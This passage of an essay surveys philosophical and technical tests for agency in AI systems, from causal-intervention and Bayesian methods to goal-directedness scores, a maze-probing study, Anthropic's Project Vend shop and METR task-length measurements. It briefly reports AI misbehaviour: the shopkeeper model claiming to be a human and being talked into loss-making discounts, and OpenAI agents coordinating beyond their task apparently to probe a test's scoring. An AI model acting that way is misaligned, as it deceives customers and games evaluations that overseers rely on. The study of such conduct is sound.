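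Bringsjord and his colleagues wanted to detect minds and creativity, not agency in the minimal sense, but their test has the same problem as Wyard's. If a step-by-step record counts as an explanation, no program that a computer can replay will ever pass. If an explanation has to be something a person can understand, a language model might pass with an ordinary limerick, then fail once an engineer had worked out how it finds its rhymes.

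The engineering condition is meant to exclude results that the builders planned, but it is hard to apply to a language model. Nobody planned that particular limerick, but the developers trained the model to write whatever people ask for.

### Changing what an action does

Wyard and Bringsjord both start from something that has already happened, but a researcher can also interfere with a system and see how it responds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing what to do in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. On this definition, it doesn't matter whether the system is deterministic or whether anyone can follow its workings.

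Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can aim left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it aimed only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it aims left, its chance is 0.30, so it should aim right. If the experimenters instead usually put the cheese on the left, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will aim left. The same thing happens if they leave the cheese alone but make the ice so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. It should then aim away from the cheese to reach it. The mouse needs time to learn what has changed, so the experimenters have to keep each change in place over many trials.

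The experimenters can also discover what the mouse wants by breaking one causal link at a time, which separates its goal from the steps that lead to it. Suppose they hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese would no longer have any reason to adjust to the ice, while one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adjusting.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 18 switches the heater on, then switches it off when the room reaches 20. Suppose somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on at 18 degrees and leaves it running as the room falls to 17 and then 16, because its rule is to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 20. It responds to the temperature but not to the change in what its own action does. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not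 an agent.

The thermostat has that rule because its designer chose it. If she had known that the heater would cool the room, she would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on above 20 degrees. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it would have adapted, so on this definition that system is an agent. The same is true for a program that learns by reinforcement and then stops learning. The finished program keeps its policy when the world changes, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world.

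This agrees with Heider and Simmel's film, where the purposes came from the people who arranged the shapes. It is still an odd way to talk, and Roman Leventov, commenting on the online summary of *Discovering Agents*, objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would not expect one to include the history of its manufacture. Counting that history as part of the agent also seems unnecessary for the thermostat, since its designer was already an agent. It is more informative for trained programs, because an automatic procedure adapts them and may arrive at a policy nobody had thought of.

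The definition is stricter than the minimal one. The kitchen robot goes round a chair because its program has a rule for obstacles. To test it in the way Kenton and his colleagues suggest, you would swap the cables to its motors, so that each command to turn left turned it right. A robot with a fixed program would drive away from the can and fail, while one that detected the problem and corrected its steering would pass.

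Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into algorithms that take the results of such experiments and draw a diagram of the agents and their goals. They prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose what is best for their goals. The method also mishandles some cases of cooperation. If a person and a robot assistant want exactly the same outcome, it wrongly treats them as one agent.

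*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that Kenton and his colleagues don't say what makes something a mechanism. Their algorithm needs separate variables for a system's mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is, and for events, such as where the mouse ends up. The same system can be described with or without the mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in one description but not the other.

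### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which kind of description predicts a system's behaviour better. They describe a device by how it reacts to each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The idea is a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance. Let *A* be the probability of the observed behaviour according to the agent descriptions, and *D* its probability according to the device descriptions. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

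probability that it is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Suppose a toy car passes six junctions, turning left or right at each. The way to its charger is left five times and then right, but the car turns left all six times. If it is an agent that wants to reach the charger and takes the correct turn 90% of the time, the probability of this route is 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or about 0.059. If it is a device that turns at random, the probability is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the car is an agent is 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.016), or about 79%.

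A different device would make the route more likely. A car with a bent axle might turn left 95% of the time, which gives six left turns a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. If we compare the agent with this device instead, the probability that the car is an agent falls to about 7%. The car's behaviour is the same in both calculations, so the result depends on which devices we consider.

Orseau and his colleagues spread the probability over a large set of devices in advance, so that they could not pick a convenient one afterwards. They tested the method in a small grid world containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each move a device made depended on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different sets of reactions. An agent wanted to reach one of the four balloons and sometimes made mistakes. For some of the paths, the table gives the negative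 natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to them, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the first path the difference is 6.85, so the agent descriptions made it about 940 (*e*⁶·⁸⁵) times more probable. The slow path to the blue balloon also counted as an agent's, despite its detours. The circular path was far easier to explain as a set of reactions. Neither kind of description predicted the random path well, but the device descriptions did slightly better and ended with a probability of 92%.

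The result can depend heavily on which kinds of agent the test considers. In one example, a triangle moved towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device descriptions scored 64.5 on this path, and agents with one fixed goal scored 92.1. Lower scores indicate a better fit, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and his colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the triangle looked like an agent.

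They also noticed a problem with counting every possible program as a device. A program could contain a goal and a method for working out how to reach it, and so behave just like an agent. Its description would be longer than the agent's only by the length of the method. If shorter descriptions start with a higher probability, the agent description would have a limited advantage that further observation could not increase. One remedy they consider is to penalise programs that take a long time to run.

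Kenton and colleagues object that this approach is based only on what a system actually does. The rock that happens to fit its pipe could pass for an agent, because nobody has changed the pipe. They add that when a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is so simple to describe that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

The three approaches disagree about ordinary things. The table applies each to a stone, a thermostat and the network that, after training, chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

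| System | Wyard | Kenton and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Not an agent | Not an agent | Device |
| Thermostat | Machine | Agent only with its designer | On the borderline |
| AlphaGo's network | Machine | Agent only with its training | Agent |

Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A description of AlphaGo's network as a device would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but describing it as wanting to win at go is simple. Kenton and colleagues require more than a simple description of what the network does. If the rules of go changed so that the loser won, the finished network would keep playing to win by the old rules.

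### Does it depend on how you look?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that measuring a system's agency requires first making certain choices, which together they call a reference frame. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions (a boundary, a source of action, a goal and adaptation) and claim that each depends on such a choice.

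They take an example of a boundary from the physicist Niels Bohr. If a person is holding a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model, as Kenton and colleagues had already accepted. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* later adds the words "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions" to the abstract.

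Goals are the hardest to pin down, because we can describe anything as if it had one. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sends the same signal has the goal of sending that signal, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. We also have to choose what counts as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if adapting means changing the output, but not if it means changing the rule. The thermostat with the rewired heater adapts only in the first sense.

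Abel and his colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. The argument shows that people who disagree about a thermostat may be talking about different things, since one may be including the designer. But they also call the choice of frame arbitrary, and their examples don't establish that. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but somebody standing on the track has good reason to care about its speed relative to the ground. There is also a reason to reject a frame in which rocks try to impress observers, because it predicts nothing that physics doesn't already predict. Abel and his colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain.

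### Testing a language model

To apply the method of Kenton and his colleagues to a language model, a researcher would need to change what the model's outputs do and let the model learn of the change. Suppose a model manages your calendar, and a developer swaps two commands, so that the one for adding appointments now deletes them and vice versa. After reading about one failure, the model starts using the other command to add appointments. The developer could then break the link to the supposed goal, perhaps by telling the model that you have stopped using the calendar, and see whether it still switches commands.

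Even with a clear result, whether the system adapted would depend on the frame we choose. The model's internal numbers are the same before and after the swap. If its policy is the rule those numbers fix for every text it might read, it hasn't adapted and has only responded to a new text, as a thermostat responds to a new temperature. If we draw the boundary round one conversation, the combination of model and text began with one way of using the calendar and learned another. That combination also seemed the best candidate for a minimal agent when we asked who is speaking in a chatbot.

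To test a language model, the method of Orseau and colleagues would need a list of possible goals and a list of possible devices, each assigning a probability to a long record of the model's behaviour. One of the devices is the model itself, which predicts its own outputs as well as anything could. But if it has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, its description is 16 trillion bits long. "It wants to help the user" is much shorter, but comparing the two would require calculating the most helpful reply at every point in the record, which is far harder than finding the shortest route to an object.

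Neither group reports trying this. Orseau and his colleagues tested their method on the moving triangle, and Kenton and his colleagues worked through diagrams of small systems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* as theoretical and impractical to apply, and offers its own measure of goal-directedness instead.

The idea behind the algorithm is still useful to somebody phoning a bank. Suppose callers began to hang up whenever the voice apologised. A human clerk would probably stop apologising within hours. An automated voice that keeps no record between calls would go on apologising until somebody at the bank noticed the hang-ups and rewrote its instructions. Under Kenton and his colleagues' definition, the agent would then include the bank.

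## Do a machine's actions show what its words cannot?

Swapping a machine's commands to see whether it adapts requires some control over the machine, and most people can only watch what it does. Descartes thought watching would be enough, because a machine would sooner or later fail at something any person could do. We can also reverse his test, because a machine's completion of a long and awkward job may be better evidence that it has a goal than anything it says about one.

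### Why action might be better evidence

A model can generate a one-sentence claim that it has moved your appointment to Tuesday, but moving it requires finding the right calendar, detecting that Tuesday morning is full and trying the afternoon.

Errors also accumulate. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, point out that a person chatting with a model keeps ignoring its wrong answers and steering it back. Without that person, one mistake becomes the starting point for the next. They imagine a program that bakes a cake with 98% accuracy and still leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step has a 98% chance of going right, and no later step can repair a mistake, the chance of completing *n* steps is 0.98*ⁿ*, which is 82% for 10 steps, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. A system that regularly completes 100 steps must either make far fewer mistakes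 or correct the ones it makes. We would expect an agent to correct them, as when the kitchen robot goes round a chair.

A series of actions is also harder to copy than a sentence such as "I want to finish the job". The steps somebody else took to finish a job will work again only if everything happens as it did then, and they can fail simply because a supplier has run out of stock.

However, developers now train models on records of people and programs using computers, as well as on ordinary prose. A model may retry a failed command with a small change because thousands of records show programmers doing that. The mimicry argument therefore applies to actions too, at least for familiar jobs with familiar obstacles, and how a model handles unfamiliar jobs remains better evidence of agency.

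Developers also reward models for completing whole tasks. This strengthens whatever works, even if nobody has ever done it that way, so it isn't copying. It may give a model a goal, or only a set of habits that happened to earn reward. To find out which, researchers have to observe what the model does when those habits stop working.

### Does a model use the abilities it has?

A student who fails an exam may not know the material, or may not have tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate these explanations for machines. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as follows:

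goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The tests took place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks were 8 and 8.5 centimetres high, a single reading of each would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging 16 readings of each would reduce that to about 4%.

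Everitt and his colleagues also had each model separately estimate the height of one block. They used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it took the same care in the larger task. Suppose towers made from random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's actual towers average 16.5. The model's score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

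Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each number of blocks from three to five. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it went ahead without them and its towers were not the best possible.

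A model might do worse on a larger task only because it has more text to keep track of. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in one long conversation, and the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not close the gap.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks and in a test where their tower fell down and they could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But the researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how fully the newest models use their abilities.

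A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and his colleagues note that developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. Similarly, a person who measures a shelf only once before cutting it may want to save time for something else.

A high score doesn't prove agency either. A short program that measured every block 100 times and stacked the two tallest would score close to 1, because it uses every ability it has. The test is most informative when we already have some reason to think a system has a goal.

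### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, bases a numerical measure on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure is how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse can tell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. MacDermott and his colleagues work out what a cheese-seeking mouse would do at every level of skill, assuming as little else about it as possible. They then pick the level that best predicts the real mouse, which here is a mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time. To score a prediction, they take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, and average the results:

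0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gives each direction a probability of one half, and ln 0.5 is about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that wandered at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

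The score for pursuing a goal is lower when the goal is easier to reach. MacDermott and his colleagues computed the best behaviour for a figure that has to reach a goal in a grid without being blown over a cliff. This behaviour scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when they extended it to three squares. More routes led to the larger goal, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the figure was aiming for it.

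For language models, the result depends heavily on which outcome we measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing that. MacDermott and his colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. Scoring it on what the text brings about, such as whether an appointment is added to the calendar, could give a high or a low result. This is a more exact reason for preferring actions to words, because an outcome is evidence of a goal only if the system could have missed it.

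Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They discuss the example of a mouse looking for cheese. If they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, nobody can tell determined pursuit from wandering. They also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. When two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

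The black hole shows that some situations give no evidence about goals, which is a reason to test the mouse somewhere else. The question about the cheese is harder, but it arises for people too. The woman who buys a ticket for *Orlando* may want to hear Handel or just want an evening out. We could find out by seeing whether she still goes when the opera puts on Verdi. There may be no final answer to exactly what she wants, but that doesn't mean she has no goals.

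### Reading a model's map

The minimal definition of agency also requires a machine to represent its surroundings, which is hard to establish from behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's inner workings as well as its moves. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text picture of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal one square at a time.

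The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger. On grids of 7 by 7 squares, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% on grids of 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as going right.

The researchers then put a locked door in the way and a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and his colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys usually help in games. If so, some of what looked like planning in the version with the door was also habit, which the researchers could detect only because they removed the door.

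To look for a map inside the model, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network to work out what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The smaller network was right about 70% of the time, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if this map had been accurate. Many of the model's failures may therefore have come from inaccurate information about where things were.

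It is less clear whether the model used this map to choose its moves. When the researchers altered its internal activity to shift the goal, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They consider the causal link unproven. The smaller network may be extracting information about the grid that the model itself doesn't use in that form.

### Running a shop

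Workplaces are much less tidy than a grid. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to the instructions, quoted in Willison's blog post *Project Vend*, the model owned a vending machine, its task was to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office's messaging system.

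The shopkeeper, which Anthropic called Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But it lost money, and employees talked it into selling things, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". Six months later, the company recalled that Claudius had at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

A conversation about shopkeeping would probably have hidden most of this. Claude can explain that a shop should not sell goods for less than they cost, so ignorance does not explain why it sold tungsten cubes at a loss. On Everitt and his colleagues' approach, the model seems to have had an ability it didn't use. A competing goal could also explain the losses, since developers train models to be helpful and its customers were asking for discounts, which a timid human shopkeeper might grant too.

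Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools had made the business profitable. Anthropic had used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and opened shops in New York and London. People could still manipulate the shopkeeper, and it still made legal mistakes.

The profit is evidence of more competent action, but the people who improved the tools deserve some of the credit. The Decoder adds that such agents tend to be too friendly without strict guidelines. A rule against selling below cost would prevent another loss on tungsten cubes, but the person who wrote the rule would have corrected the mistake. To find out how much the shopkeeper could correct on its own, we would need to know how often it changed a losing policy before anyone told it to.

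### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave figures of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

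These figures imply a large fall in the rate of mistakes that ruin a task. If the risk of such a mistake is the same for every minute of work a person would need, a model that succeeds half the time on 3.5-minute tasks has an 18% risk per minute, and one that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks has a risk of about 0.07% per minute. No model could keep the risk that low over many different tasks by repeating fixed series of steps, so the measurements are good evidence that these systems adjust to what happens.

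Even so, task length doesn't measure agency. METR measures a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. Adding up a million receipts would take a person a long time, but a spreadsheet can do it in a moment without pursuing any goal. A cat stalking a bird is an agent, but it would fail every one of METR's software tasks. METR also sets the tasks, so success doesn't show whether a model would adopt a goal nobody had given it.

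In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents worked together in ways that went well beyond their task. This is evidence that such systems can settle on intermediate aims that nobody assigned and coordinate to achieve them. It doesn't show that they had any purpose unrelated to the task. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

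### Does an agent have to care?

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn". He was writing about what it takes to understand ordinary language, but the complaint applies to action too. A human shopkeeper who loses money may worry about paying the rent, whereas for the AI shopkeeper Claudius, losing money meant a lower balance.

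Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers may do far better than people, from judgment. Judgment requires commitment to the world, which means holding one's beliefs answerable to how things are and taking responsibility for getting them right.

Suppose a surveyor's map shows a bridge where there is only a river. She could calculate faultlessly from the map without using judgment. If she used judgment, she would treat the map as wrong because it didn't match the river, and she would care that somebody might drive into the water. A machine shopkeeper with the kind of commitment Smith describes might have been alarmed to discover that it had no body and so could not wear a blazer.

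Some of this commitment should show in what a system does. A committed surveyor checks her map when something looks wrong, and changes it even if that means more work. Researchers could give a machine a faulty record and see whether it investigates, even when nobody would notice if it didn't. In one run of Everitt and his colleagues' experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed a small test of this kind when it wrote that it had too few measurements but carried on. In another run, it measured the two tallest blocks again "to be sure" and built the best tower.

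Smith would probably not accept any number of successful checks as proof that a machine cares, because it could simply reckon that checking is useful. William James raised the same difficulty with an imagined sweetheart who behaves perfectly but might have no feelings for her lover. If caring never affects what a system does, no test of its actions can detect whether it cares.

### Does an agent have to keep itself going?

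Barandiaran and his colleagues say an agent must maintain itself, but this requirement doesn't mention feelings. They add that an agent's norms must come from what it needs to continue existing. Sugar is good for a bacterium, and some chemicals are bad for it, because of how its own metabolism keeps it alive, so nobody has to set these norms for it. To count as an agent, the bacterium must also regulate its own interactions with its surroundings. If a nurse meets all of a hospital patient's needs, the nurse is the one acting.

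Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to ChatGPT. They argue that it isn't a self-maintaining individual, because people build it and keep it running. It is hard even to say whether the system is the network, the text passing through it or the hardware underneath. Its norms come from its training, and nothing it does puts its own existence at risk. They are more generous about the last condition, because a program that lets a model write its own plans and use tools gives the model a larger part in starting and directing what happens.

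They conclude that ChatGPT is an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks", which can take part in a conversation without being an autonomous agent. On their account, a person acts while a machine only carries out operations, even when both perform the same task, so completing longer tasks would never be enough to turn operations into actions.

Claudius illustrates what they mean by norms of one's own. Its instructions said that it would go bankrupt if it ran out of money. But the bankruptcy was only a sentence in a prompt, and running out of money would not have harmed the model as a lack of sugar harms a bacterium. Anthropic could have made the threat real by deleting Claudius's notes and shutting it down when its balance reached zero. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably reply that Anthropic had still imposed the norm, whereas a bacterium's need for sugar comes from the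 same processes that make it a bacterium.

This difference is real, but it is less clear that agency depends on it. People often act against their own survival, for example by running into a burning house to rescue a child. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain such cases because they allow norms to come from a person's habits and sense of who they are, as well as from their metabolism. But this makes life less essential to their account. If a network of habits can sustain itself and supply norms, a machine that built up habits over years and acted to preserve them might qualify as an agent even without a metabolism.

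### Less demanding agents

Other philosophers think these conditions describe only one kind of agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement can be minimal agents. Such a system acts on its surroundings, receives feedback about how well it did, and changes its behaviour to do better. He thinks systems that also use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may, in a sense, act for reasons. Neither claim requires the system to be alive or to care about the result.

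Whether a system pursues a goal is a separate question from where the goal came from. A child who reaches for the sugar bowl has a goal, even though nobody chooses what tastes sweet to them. The same reply applies to a defender of Haugeland, who could object that reward is only a number that engineers have chosen. Butlin's argument applies more easily to a program that is still learning than to a finished language model, whose internal numbers no longer change. The finished model can get feedback only through the text it is given, such as a message that a command has failed.

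In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung proposes describing each system's profile of agency instead of looking for a single dividing line. The profile covers how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan and whether it can act for reasons. A chatbot might plan better than a cat but affect the world less directly.

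*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, takes a similar approach. It lists seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, working out what to expect from each possible action, choosing between actions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this more or less independently. A motion-activated light switch has hardly any of them. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva is some kind of agent. They take the same view of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout and starts work when the floor is dusty.

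Claudius would rate higher than the larva on planning, since it could search for a supplier before ordering stock. It learned poorly from unexpected results in the first phase. Anthropic gave it its main goal, but Chai and Railton don't think this rules out agency. They observe that most current AI agents get their goals from their users but form their own sub-goals and plans.

A profile can also explain why people who agree about what a machine does still disagree about whether it is an agent. *Transforming Agency* rules out language models as agents because they don't maintain themselves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency that people attribute to them in certain contexts. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, the model may not be using them intentionally. Neither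 conclusion conflicts with giving Claudius a modest score for pursuing a profit.

However, a profile alone isn't enough to decide what to do. Chai and Railton's list would help an office manager choose whether to let Claudius order the stock, because she needs to know how well it plans and how readily it gives discounts. A customer whose order never arrived wants to know whom to hold responsible, and scores for planning or learning can't settle that.
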